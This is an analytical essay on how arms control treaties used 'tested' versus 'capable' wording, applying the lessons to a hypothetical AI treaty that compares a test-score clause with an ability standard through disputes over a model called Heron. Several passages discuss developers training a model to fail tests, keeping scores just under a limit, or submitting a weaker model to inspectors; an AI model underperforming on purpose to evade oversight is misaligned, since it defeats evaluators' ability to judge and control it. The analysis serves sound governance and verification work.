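The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range rockets each country could use to destroy the other. Each government feared that if the other built such defences, both would build more missiles to get through them. The treaty therefore allowed each side only two defended sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each.

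The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty didn't limit defences against aircraft. This raised the worry that a state might improve its anti-aircraft missiles until they could also stop strategic missiles, according to the introduction to the treaty reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. In Article VI(a), as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party therefore promises not to give its non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or parts of them in flight, and not to test this equipment "in an ABM mode".

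Each promise covers cases that the other misses. A state breaks only the promise about capabilities if it has an anti-aircraft missile that could shoot down a strategic warhead but has never tested it against one. If it fires an anti-aircraft missile at a strategic missile in a trial and finds that it can't intercept such missiles, it breaks only the promise about testing.

The treaty defined neither phrase. It didn't define "strategic ballistic missile" either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. For land-based missiles, the parties used a cutoff of 5,500 km, the shortest distance between the mainland United States and the Soviet Union. Submarines can sail close to the enemy's coast, so the list of strategic weapons also included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km.

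### What counted as a test

The American delegation gave its own reading of "tested in an ABM mode" a few weeks before the signing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists the delegation's examples, including firing an interceptor at a target that flies like a strategic missile and firing one to a height where no aircraft would be. The statement was unilateral, so it didn't bind the Soviet Union.

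The two governments agreed on a definition of "tested" in the 1978 *Agreed Statement* of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body in which they discussed compliance. An interceptor guided by an ABM radar counts as tested if it has tried to intercept a strategic missile, "regardless of whether such intercept was successful or not". A practice target counts as a strategic missile if it flies like one during the relevant part of the test.

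The definition therefore depends on the conditions of the test, not on its result, so a state couldn't keep a weapon lawful by making it miss. Clause T lacks this protection, because a developer could keep a model lawful by making it score badly.

The definition postponed discussion of interceptors that need no ABM radar, and it exempted radars that track satellites or give early warning of an attack. In 2000 the Congressional Research Service still described the definition's provisions as classified, so for more than two decades the public couldn't properly check an accusation against them.

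The Pentagon also used its own numerical thresholds, the "Foster box", named after its research director John Foster. He told the Senate in 1972 that a test was clearly not covered by the treaty if the target flew no faster than 2 km per second and the interception took place no higher than 40 km. A test beyond those figures received a closer legal review but was not automatically a violation.

Lin (1990), in *Rationalized Speed/altitude Thresholds for ABM Testing*, argued that judgments of compliance were still "highly subjective" and proposed that both countries adopt speed and altitude thresholds. Any test would count as an ABM test if the target was moving faster than 3 km per second, or was higher than 70 km, when the interceptor came closest to it.

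Lin found two faults in his own proposal. Read literally, it would forbid a space shuttle from docking with a space station, so it needed an exception for slow approaches. It would also permit trials of weapons that hit missiles just after launch, while they are still low and slow. He could patch both faults because he could list the situations in which objects meet at high speed. The drafters of a test for general research ability would have to anticipate many more situations. Lin also wanted the numbers to supplement judgment, and doubted that any rule would work if the two countries lacked the will to restrict their testing.

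### Two verdicts on Soviet air defences

The Reagan administration reviewed Soviet compliance with both promises, relying on the same intelligence services and examining many of the same weapons. *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), from early 1987, concluded that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the ban on testing, because the Soviet military had repeatedly operated air-defence equipment at the same time as ABM equipment. It found the evidence insufficient to assess compliance with the promise about capabilities.

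According to a declassified CIA paper from the same period, it had "proven difficult to determine" whether air defences had gained a forbidden capability. American specialists knew a good deal about the SA-12 missile but disagreed about how far the Soviet Union could upgrade it.

This is probably the closest historical case to a direct comparison of the two wordings, and the "tested" wording gave a somewhat clearer answer. The directive also called the evidence on simultaneous operation insufficient for a full assessment, which is why it used the word "probably". The same government made the accusation and judged it, and the Soviet Union maintained that it complied fully.

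The "tested" promise was also easier to fix. In June 1985 the parties signed a common understanding about some of these simultaneous operations, and the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 202* (1985) noted that the understanding might prevent further concerns if both sides followed it. The parties could forbid a practice that observers could see, whereas the promise about capabilities gave them no similar practice to forbid.

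The administration's firmest ABM finding concerned a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI(b) required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The directives called this radar a violation outright, citing its capability as well as its location and orientation, which are much easier to prove than what a missile could do.

Circumstances can change a weapon's capability. In 1979 the Soviet Union made a political commitment not to give its Backfire bomber the capability to strike the United States. When Soviet air force Backfires moved temporarily to Arctic bases in 1983, 1984 and 1985, Washington judged this inconsistent with the commitment. The bases were closer to America, so the same aircraft could reach more targets there. Giving a model better tools raises the same difficulty under Clause A.

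### The speeds and ranges of 1997

After Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States put more effort into defences against regional missiles. Some regional missiles had long ranges, including a Chinese one that could fly 3,500 km. If missiles counted as "strategic" from the 1,400 km range of the old submarine missile, the ABM Treaty also covered defences against many regional missiles.

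American negotiators wanted a pure "tested" rule, under which the treaty would cover an interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. Russia refused because it believed American systems might be able to stop its missiles without having been tested against them. It proposed lowering the target speed to 3 km per second and capping the interceptors' own speed at 3 km per second too.

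Each government favored wording that suited its position. The United States was building the new systems and wanted them to be lawful until a test proved otherwise, while Russia feared them and wanted their potential to count. Their positions on interceptor speed also suited their interests. The US Army's THAAD interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km per second, just under the Russian cap, but the US Navy was considering interceptors with speeds of 4 to 4.8 km per second. States with leading AI models and states without them would probably divide in the same way.

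Physics made a compromise possible, because a ballistic missile's range and speed are closely linked. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that carries a warhead a distance *d* over the ground is

*v* = √(*gR* × 2*s* / (1 + *s*)), where *s* = sin(*d* / 2*R*),

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), *R* is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), and the angle is in radians. The formula gives about 2.9 km per second for a 900 km missile, 4.5 for 2,500 km, 5.2 for 3,500 km and 7.2 for 10,000 km. A line near 5 km per second separates China's regional missile from the intercontinental ones. It misses some missiles that once counted as strategic, such as a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 2,500 km that Lin mentions, but by the 1990s both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles.

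The parties signed two statements in September 1997. Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* gives the full text.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Targets allowed in tests | Up to 5 km per second and 3,500 km range | The same |
| Legal effect of staying within those limits | The system counts as having no ABM capability and as untested in an ABM mode | No automatic clearance |
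| Space-based versions | Always classed as faster | Forbidden |

For slower interceptors, numerical limits determined compliance with both the capability ban and the testing ban in Article VI(a). The parties had to treat an interceptor within those limits as lacking the forbidden capability, even if it was proven able to stop a strategic missile. For faster interceptors, each country still had to judge its own system against the older, vaguer wording of the treaty and the 1978 definition, which the 1997 text expressly left unchanged. The negotiators thus wrote a clear rule only for the systems that worried Russia least.

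To reduce the remaining doubt, the parties agreed to give notice of tests and to exchange data every year on certain systems, including each interceptor's highest demonstrated speed. They also promised to consult about any concerns. Some Russian observers took this to mean that the United States needed Russia's agreement before deploying a fast system, but the Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto.

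In 1995, the US House of Representatives tried to settle the question alone with a bill declaring that no system had ABM capabilities until it had been flight-tested against a target with a speed above 5 km per second or a range above 3,500 km. The final law dropped this declaration, which would have replaced "capable" with "tested" in American law while the other parties still read the treaty as containing both.

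The 1997 statements never took effect. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2000 that the Senate had not yet received them. The United States left the treaty in 2002, according to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*. The statements are good evidence of how negotiators can turn a vague capability into numbers, but nobody had to decide a dispute under them.

### Two meanings of "range" in the INF Treaty

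The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a "range capability" of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried. For missiles the treaty doesn't name, Article VII(4) defines a ballistic missile's range capability as "the maximum range to which it has been tested" and a cruise missile's as the distance it can cover "in its standard design mode", flying until its fuel runs out (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987).

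The article doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a cruise missile's range is harder to judge from its tests. A ballistic missile follows an arc that foreign radars can track. A cruise missile flies low under its own power, and its operators can end a test early with fuel still in the tank.

States could evade the rule for ballistic missiles at both ends of the banned range. A missile that could fly 700 km stays lawful if nobody tests it beyond 490 km. A single flight of more than 5,500 km also exempts a missile, even if its owner intends it for targets 2,000 km away. A state could achieve this by testing the missile with a small warhead, since a missile flies further with a lighter load.

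Critics suspected Russia of using a long test flight to keep its RS-26 missile outside the INF Treaty. The missile was widely reported to have flown about 5,800 km in a 2012 test and only about 2,000 km in later ones. Article VII(4) of the treaty classified a missile by its longest test flight, so the RS-26 counted as intercontinental and the treaty did not cover it. The "tested" rule gave a quick and certain answer, but many people thought that answer defeated the treaty's purpose.

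Washington did allege a violation over a cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) quotes the American finding that the missile had a range capability between 500 and 5,500 km. Because the treaty applies to whole types, the finding covered every missile of that type and its launchers. Russia answered that the missile could fly no more than 480 km, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

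Under the "capable" rule, Russia could not clear the missile merely by pointing to short flights. But an impartial judge would have needed to know the missile's fuel load, its engine's fuel consumption and its "standard design mode", all of which Russia knew best. The technical difference between the two sides' positions could also be very small, since a 480 km missile needs only about 4% more range to be forbidden.

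The American case relied on tests. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then under 500 km from a mobile one. Article VII(11) lets a state test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher without counting it as ground-launched, provided the missile is not meant for use on land. On Coats's account, Russia had split one prohibited test into two that each looked permitted. The exception helped Russia hide the missile's capability, but the US could use records of the same tests to help show what the missile could do.

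No neutral body decided who was right, and the United States' only effective remedy was to withdraw, which ended the ban for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, that Russia suspended its participation the same day, and that the treaty lapsed six months later.

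### Rules against holding back in a test

Arms control negotiators noticed that a "tested" rule gives states a reason to test weapons below their full strength. Under the 1991 START I treaty (text published by Equipo Nizkor), a new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads with which it had flown. A state could therefore lower its official warhead count by flying a missile with one warhead when it could carry three.

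The SALT II agreement of 1979 included a rule against a similar trick. It banned testing an existing type of intercontinental missile with a single warhead that weighed less than half of the missile's throw-weight, the load it can deliver. A missile carrying a warhead that light has room for a second one like it. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet SS-25 either was a forbidden new type of missile or, if it was an existing type as Moscow claimed, broke the half-weight rule.

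To enforce the rule, outsiders had to know what a missile carried. They learned much of this from telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union encrypted nearly all of its telemetry, which hindered American checks on key provisions of SALT II. SALT II was never ratified, so the Soviet Union had only a political duty to obey it.

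An AI treaty could likewise forbid developers from testing a model with weak tools or a small budget. The treaty would need a measure of "weak", but a model has no equivalent of throw-weight to compare the test against.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty limited the explosion itself, so it raised no separate question of capability, and neither side could dispute what a kiloton meant. The United States and the Soviet Union still argued about compliance for years.

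American scientists couldn't place instruments beside a Soviet bomb, so they estimated its yield from earthquake waves. The usual formula is *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The constant *a* depends on the rock. The rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakened the waves less than the rock beneath Nevada did, so a formula fitted to American tests overestimated Soviet yields.

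Small errors in *a* greatly change the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75, a typical value, and *a* is too low by 0.2, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A lawful 150-kiloton test would then appear to be 277 kilotons.

In December 1985 the White House found that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Federation of American Scientists had already called such charges highly suspect in March 1984. The directive of early 1987 kept the finding, although officials were still reviewing the methods behind it. The directive also acknowledged that the studies would improve the evidence only somewhat. The legal limit was exact, but the United States still accused the Soviet Union on the basis of an uncertain measurement.

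To fix this, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in 1988, with instruments close to the bomb. A protocol signed in 1990 set out agreed methods of measurement and inspection, and the treaty entered into force that December. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, and the parties changed only how they determined whether a test had exceeded it.

Two states that disagreed about Protocol P could hold a similar exercise, each testing the same model on its own equipment, to learn whether their methods agree. But nuclear scientists could check a seismic estimate against a better measurement of the same explosion, while AI testers have no way to measure a model's true ability directly.

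### Why these rules suit missiles better than AI models

Missile designers need flight tests to make a weapon work, and generals are reluctant to depend on one that has never flown its full distance. A ban on testing therefore slows development of the capability, and past tests are a fair guide to what a country can do. An AI model gains its abilities in training, and nobody has to test for an ability before it can be used. If a treaty copied the ABM Treaty's wording and forbade developers to *test* a model on month-long projects, models could still have the ability, but there would be no test results to show it.

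Flight tests are also few, large and visible from outside. Article XII of the ABM Treaty relied on this. It made each side responsible for monitoring the other with its own satellites and radars, and barred both from interfering with that monitoring or deliberately concealing things to impede it. An AI developer can run thousands of tests a day inside a building, where satellites can't observe them, so a rival state would need access to the developer's computers.

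Engineers can calculate a missile's maximum range from its fuel, engine and weight. The parties may dispute those inputs, as they did over the 9M729, but once they agree on them, they can work out the range. An AI model's size and training don't allow a similar calculation of how long a project it can finish. A better harness can also raise a model's results later, whereas a missile's fuel capacity is fixed.

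Under the INF Treaty, one missile's range decided the status of every missile of its type. A similar rule would work well for exact copies of an AI model, which are more alike than any two missiles. For modified versions, it would work as badly as a list of model names unless an AI treaty stated how much retraining makes a new type.

The 1978 rule that counts an attempted interception even if it fails may be the most useful one to borrow. An AI treaty could, for example, prohibit training a model on month-long research projects without authorisation, whatever the model scores on tests. A developer would then gain nothing by making the model fail its tests. Inspectors would still have to detect the training, and the rule would not cover a model that acquired the same ability from ordinary training.

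## How would a contested finding come out under each wording?

The missile treaties had no neutral judge. Suppose an AI treaty has one, an expert panel that neither the accuser nor the accused controls. A state complains to the panel about Heron, a hypothetical model owned by a company in another state.

Suppose Suite S has 200 tasks, so Clause T's 60% limit is 120 passes. The fuller version of Clause A forbids Heron if it completes at least half of a fair sample of month-long projects on the first attempt, unaided and for no more than $50,000 each. The table compares four alternative sets of facts.

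| Facts about Heron | Clause T | Clause A | Who holds the key evidence | Where the disagreement moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It scores 58%, but company records show it finishing month-long projects | Lawful | Forbidden, if the records hold up | The accused state | T: whether the testers tried hard enough. A: whether the projects were a fair sample |
| It scores 63% because test tasks leaked, and it fails comparable new tasks | Forbidden | Lawful on this evidence | The accused state for the leak, the panel for the new tasks | T: whether a leaked score counts. A: whether the new tasks are comparable |
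| Two laboratories that follow Protocol P get 57% and 62% | Forbidden if one run is enough, lawful if the panel averages | The scores don't settle it | The two laboratories | T: which result counts. A: what other evidence exists |
| Nobody has tested it, and only its finished work is known | No finding on the model | Forbidden only if nothing else explains the work | The accuser at first, then the accused state | T: access to the model. A: who did the work |

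### A score of 58% and a record of finished projects

Heron passes 116 of the 200 tasks, four short of the limit. A former employee gives the panel company logs of 40 month-long projects that staff assigned to Heron. It finished 27 of them within Clause A's conditions.

Under Clause T, the panel can't use the logs, so the accuser has to challenge the score, perhaps by claiming that the testers gave Heron poor tools. If Protocol P lists the exact tools, the claim fails. If it requires testers to make every reasonable effort, the panel has to decide what effort was reasonable, a kind of judgment the parties hoped to avoid by using a score.

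Under Clause A, the logs are strong evidence. A model with a true success rate of 50% would finish 27 or more of 40 projects only about 2% of the time. But staff may have chosen projects that suited Heron and given the rest to people, and only the accused state can supply the full list of projects.

The panel also has to check that the logs are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses having inspectors re-run part of a declared computing job in a data centre that both sides trust. The panel could repeat some of Heron's projects in the same way. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order", because both governments must be confident that it won't leak their secrets.

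### A score of 63% from leaked tasks

Heron now passes 126 tasks, and Clause T forbids it. The accused state replies that 90 of the tasks had leaked into the training data. Heron passed all 90, but only 36 of the other 110, or 33%. The panel writes 200 new tasks of the same kind, and Heron passes 62 of them, or 31%. The two rates are close, which supports the state's explanation.

A leak of the test tasks makes no difference under Clause T, which has no exception for leaks. With one, the accused state would probably have to prove the leak by opening its company's training data to the panel, and it might have to admit that the company obtained secret tasks improperly. But an exception would be fairer to developers who collected the tasks by accident from public websites. Without one, a hostile state could publish the tasks where a rival's developers gather training text, to try to push the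 rival's models over the limit.

Under Clause A, the new tasks count for more than the old ones, because Heron can't have memorised them. The accuser will say the new tasks are harder. The panel can check this by giving both sets to several other models that never saw Suite S. If those models score about the same on both sets, difficulty doesn't explain Heron's drop. The panel has to run the new tasks itself, since the accused state benefits whenever Heron fails and might have trained it to do badly.

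Clause A gives the better result here, though the error under Clause T is fairly easy to fix, because the company could train a new version without the leaked tasks.

### Two laboratories that disagree

One laboratory records 114 passes and the other 124. Chance alone can produce a gap this large, so the difference does not mean that either laboratory made a mistake.

Clause T covers any model that "scores 60% or more" but doesn't specify how many runs count. On a literal reading, the valid score of 62% is enough to forbid Heron. If the panel combines the runs, Heron has 238 passes in 400 attempts, or 59.5%, and is lawful because it is two passes short of 60%. A third run would settle the matter only if the parties agreed beforehand to use the majority or the average.

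The drafters could solve this problem with one sentence in the treaty, before any dispute began. If the panel chooses a rule after both results are known, everyone can see which state each rule favours, and the panel will look as if it is choosing the winner. The laboratories can supply complete records, so the panel needs little from the accused state except a copy of the model.

The five-point gap matters much less under Clause A. Both scores are close to the limit, and neither is direct evidence of month-long work. The panel would do better to set Heron a trial of 20 month-long projects, which would cost up to $1 million in computing. If Heron finished ten or eleven, the panel would still be unsure, so the result would depend on which side had to prove its case.

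### Finished work and no test

In the last set of facts, the accused state has never submitted Heron for testing. Foreign analysts know only that a laboratory with ten engineers completed 120 month-long software projects in six months. Ten engineers do 60 months of work in that time, so the other 60 came from somewhere else.

Without a test, the panel has no score to apply Clause T to. The accuser might argue that a model "scores 60%" if it *would* do so when tested, just as a parked car can be one that does 200 km/h. The clause can be read that way, but the panel would have to estimate the result of a test that nobody has run. If the treaty obliges states to submit their models for testing, a refusal breaks that duty, and the panel can make a finding on the refusal alone.

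Access wouldn't end the dispute, because the state could submit a weaker model under Heron's name. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties of evaluating another country's models, along with keeping both sides' secrets and making the evaluation effective. One solution is to run the test inside a secure part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then check that the tested model matches the one used in training or deployment. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

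Under Clause A, the panel can start from the 120 projects, but it has to rule out other explanations. The laboratory may have hired contractors, or its engineers may have worked twice as fast with Heron's help. The second explanation accounts for the whole output and would make Heron lawful, since Clause A forbids only a model that works without human help. The panel could use payroll records, computing bills and staff testimony to tell these possibilities apart. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent.

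In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice dealt with evidence that only the accused state held. Britain had lost sailors to mines in Albanian waters and couldn't prove directly that Albania knew about them. The court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the area. It still required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt, and it held Albania responsible. A panel that followed this approach could draw conclusions from the 120 projects, but faster engineers are a plausible innocent explanation, which would prevent a finding against Heron.

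### Precise rules and open standards

Legal scholars call a precise command a **rule** (such as a speed limit) and an open one a **standard** (such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed). Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge fills in a standard afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for judges to apply later.

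Clause T is a rule and Clause A is a standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that Clause T costs $180 million more to prepare, because somebody has to build Suite S and Protocol P, and that each contested finding costs $29 million more under Clause A. Clause T is then cheaper overall if there are at least seven contested findings (180 ÷ 29 ≈ 6.2). Treaty parties might not have that many in a generation, so the rarity of breaches seems to favour the standard.

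However, Kaplow also counts the cost to those who have to obey the law. Breaches may be rare, but every developer near the limit has to work out where it stands before each large training run. If 40 such decisions a year each cost $2 million more under Clause A, Clause T saves $80 million a year and repays its extra cost in a little over two years. But replacing the test suite every 14 months, about how long FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted, would cost about $154 million a year, which is more than Clause T saves.

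The theory also predicts that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. This is a good argument for Clause T when it comes to honest developers, but a state that wants a forbidden model can use the same certainty to keep the model's score at 58%.

The usual case for a standard is weaker in a treaty, for two reasons. In domestic law, a standard becomes clearer as courts decide cases, as the European ban on defeat devices did from 2020. If a treaty panel hears one dispute in ten years, Clause A stays almost as unclear as when the parties signed it. A standard also leaves more room for strategy by whoever knows the facts best, which in a dispute over Heron is the accused state.

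If a forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, nobody should choose a clause to save $29 million on a hearing. The choice should depend mainly on how often each clause gives the wrong answer and how bad each kind of mistake is. A test-score rule makes predictable mistakes, such as clearing Heron at 58%, while a panel judging underlying ability makes mistakes that are harder to foresee.

### Can the panel look past a low score?

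The accuser could accept that Heron scored 58% and ask the panel to interpret Clause T more generously. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the rules on interpretation. China has joined the Convention, and the United States has signed but not ratified it, though it treats much of it as customary law.

Article 31 requires the panel to read Clause T in good faith, by its ordinary meaning, its context, and the treaty's object and purpose. The accuser would stress purpose, arguing that the parties wanted to prevent models that can do long research projects unaided, that the company's own logs are evidence of such a model, and that a reading that permits it defeats the treaty.

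The accused state has the better answer. A treaty's purpose helps a reader choose between meanings the words allow, and "60% or more" can't mean 58%. If the panel may disregard a score of 58% because Heron has the ability, it must also disregard a score of 63% when leaked tasks explain the result. Clause T would then mean the same as Clause A, which the parties could have adopted but didn't.

The International Court of Justice refused a similar request in 1950. The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent certain disputes to commissions. Each side was to appoint one member, and the UN Secretary-General could choose the third if the two sides didn't agree on one. The three governments blocked the procedure by appointing nobody. The Court held that the Secretary-General couldn't name a third member when one side hadn't appointed its own. The three governments had broken their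 obligations, but the Court said its duty was to interpret treaties, not to revise them. A state that refused to submit Heron for testing would similarly be in breach of a duty, but the main procedure couldn't be applied to it.

Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets an interpreter consult the negotiating record when the ordinary reading leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The accuser could argue that it is absurd to clear a model whose developer has recorded the forbidden ability. But any numerical limit permits some cases just below it, and negotiators who choose a number accept this. The record might also weaken the accuser's case if it showed that the parties had considered and rejected a clause like Clause A.

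Article 26 obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, which helps the accuser more when the dispute is about how the test was run. If the company trained Heron to fail Suite S, or hid a better set of tools that Protocol P required, the panel could declare the score invalid and order another test. It would need evidence of the manipulation, and there would be none if the company had obtained the 58% score honestly.

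Drafters can strengthen this position by adding a sentence to Clause T that invalidates any score the developer lowered on purpose, which would give the panel explicit text to apply. They could also state in the treaty's preamble which ability the score represents. That would help the panel interpret ambiguous terms such as "reasonable effort" in Protocol P, though it wouldn't change the number.

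### Do precise lines stop evasion?

Two posts by writers who want to stop the development of AGI, meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's, disagree about how precise a ban must be. In the 2024 post *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt asks whether fuzzy definitions are really an obstacle. The post is tentative, and tsvibt claims to know almost nothing about policy. Its main example is murder. Whether a killing is murder depends on whether the killer intended it and whether they reasonably feared for their life. Courts can't observe either, yet they regularly decide such cases.

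The author also argues that a ban could work without being fully enforceable. Many researchers want to publish their work and have society's approval, so making the research illegal would slow it even if some people could get away with it. This may be true of scientists in open universities, but it applies less to researchers whose government orders them to work in secret and gives them the approval they want.

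Hernandez (2025), a lawyer with experience in technology companies, replied in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. She accepts that ordinary law tolerates fuzzy definitions, but says it can do so because society can absorb the mistakes. A wrong verdict in a murder trial is a tragedy but doesn't end civilisation. Murderers also go to prison, whereas she expects an AGI ban to begin as product safety law, with fines that companies can treat as a business expense.

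She mainly objects to a ban on whatever could cause human extinction, which she considers useless because nobody could apply it until the harm had happened. She wants precise limits on the abilities that make catastrophe possible, and compares AI companies to multinationals that legally avoid tax. She roughly estimates that the multinationals get away with about 80% of what the law was meant to prevent, and argues that a ban on AGI must not be "80% avoided".

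The tax example is weaker support for precise lines than she suggests. Because a tax rule is precise, companies can arrange their affairs to fall just inside it and prove it with audited books. Heron, at 58%, would be in the same position. A lawyer working in Tokyo commented under her post that the Japanese tax authority is more willing than Western ones to punish companies that obey the text of a rule but defeat its spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions to give them some certainty, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernandez replied that companies might move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. Japan's approach also depends on an authority that companies trust to be fair and can't refuse to obey, and a treaty panel may lack both the trust and the power.

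She also cites figures from nuclear arms control, including 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, these precise numbers guide inspections and export controls but don't define a banned weapon. The first two help international inspectors decide how closely to look for missing material, and a state that secretly diverted 7 kg of plutonium to a bomb programme would still break its obligations. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporters.

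Hernandez gives autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception only as illustrations of abilities to ban. They are closer to Clause A than to Clause T, since a panel would still have to decide what counts as "systematic" or "at scale". Her argument supports naming particular abilities in advance, and attaching serious penalties to them, more than it supports choosing a score.

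The murder comparison also has a limit. Courts show that judges can infer something they can't observe, as the panel would have to do under Clause A. But a criminal court usually has a body, a suspect in custody, and the power to search a house and summon witnesses. States would have to grant the panel such powers in the treaty. A criminal court also acquits when it has a reasonable doubt, so it lets some guilty people go.

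### An ability-based definition with test-based thresholds

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, want governments to replace computing limits with tests of dangerous tasks, though they write about American export controls, not treaties. In their account, US policy never settled what "weaponization" of AI meant, so it targeted the amount of computing instead of the harm. Without an agreed harm, officials could easily renegotiate the limits. The US government issued a broad framework for controlling AI exports in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy.

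Their definition covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help with either. Under the capability half, which works like Clause A, a system able to design new pathogens counts as weaponised whatever its developer intended. "Immediate" includes abilities that someone could add with cheap modifications, but it excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets. A similar phrase could help the drafters of Clause A decide how much extra training to allow for.

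Gupta and Reddie then use benchmarks to set the regulatory thresholds. Evaluators would specify the data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware for each test. The tests would check whether a model can do a task, rather than whether it knows the relevant facts. Evaluators would keep the tests "live" by running them continuously as methods improve, and the Commerce Department would update its limits on hardware and software based on the results.

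Their tests thus provide evidence about a separately defined danger. The leaked tasks in Heron's case would cause less trouble under such a scheme, because evaluators could replace them and test again. In the case of the 58% score, the company's logs would fit the definition's focus on demonstrated ability. But the definition covers harm and advantage in conflict, so Heron's research ability alone wouldn't meet it.

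The scheme relies on one government that can change its own limits after each result. In a treaty, the accused state might have to consent to the change. The researchers concede that developers can optimise for benchmarks, and that a central testing body could favour whoever has the best access to it. They recommend procedures for contesting results and evaluators who are independent of the companies. On a treaty panel, members from rival states would need to be equally independent of their governments.

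The American example suggests a weakness in Clause T, because a threshold is easy to bargain over when the treaty doesn't state the danger it is based on. If the parties never wrote down why they chose 60%, a state whose model scored 63% could propose raising the threshold to 65%, and the others would have no agreed reason to refuse.

### The cost of a false accusation and of a missed breach

A panel that is unsure about Heron has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that Heron has the forbidden ability, *M* the harm from missing a breach and *F* the harm from a false finding. Ruling against Heron does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed breach is ten times as bad as a false finding, the panel should rule against Heron when *p* is above about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad,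 the threshold falls to about 1%.

Supporters of a ban fear irreversible disasters, so they would choose a high value for *M*. In their view, the rule that permits Heron at 58%, despite its 27 finished projects, leads to the worse kind of mistake. The mistake would also be public, so other states would learn that a model with the forbidden ability is lawful if it scores low enough, and some might build one.

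But a high rate of false findings can lead to more missed breaches, because false findings can drive states out of the treaty. Suppose the panel examines 50 models a year, one of which is over the limit. If it wrongly condemns 10% of the lawful ones, it makes about five false findings for each correct one. If each false finding has a 5% chance of driving out a leading AI state, the chance that one leaves within a year is about 22%. If the panel wrongly condemned only 1%, that chance would fall to about 2.5%, though the panel would probably miss more real breaches. One departure can end a ban for everyone, as it did with the INF Treaty.

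Rivals can also exploit a false finding. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, so a state that wanted to escape the ban could accuse another on weak evidence and hope that the panel agreed.

How much evidence the panel should require depends on what follows a finding. If the accused state must delete Heron at once, a mistake could destroy years of work. If the state only has to stop using the model and place its files under seal for three months while the panel runs more tests, a mistake causes a delay, and the panel can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The delay might still be expensive in a fast-moving industry, and the state would have to trust the seal.

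Clause A can allow for such steps more easily, because the panel can order a temporary halt on suspicion and require strong proof for a permanent ban. In the Syrian cases, OPCW investigators used an intermediate standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Clause T does not easily allow for degrees of suspicion about ability, because a score of 58% is below the limit whatever the other evidence. Its drafters could require a second test for any model that scored between 50% and 60%. That would give Heron's accuser another chance, but the finding would still depend on the test score.

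## Can a treaty use both wordings, and who keeps the tests up to date?

A treaty can define prohibited models by their ability and still use test scores as evidence. Its drafters then have to decide how much a score proves, whether a low score proves as much as a high one, and who replaces the tests when newer models make them obsolete.

### Four combinations

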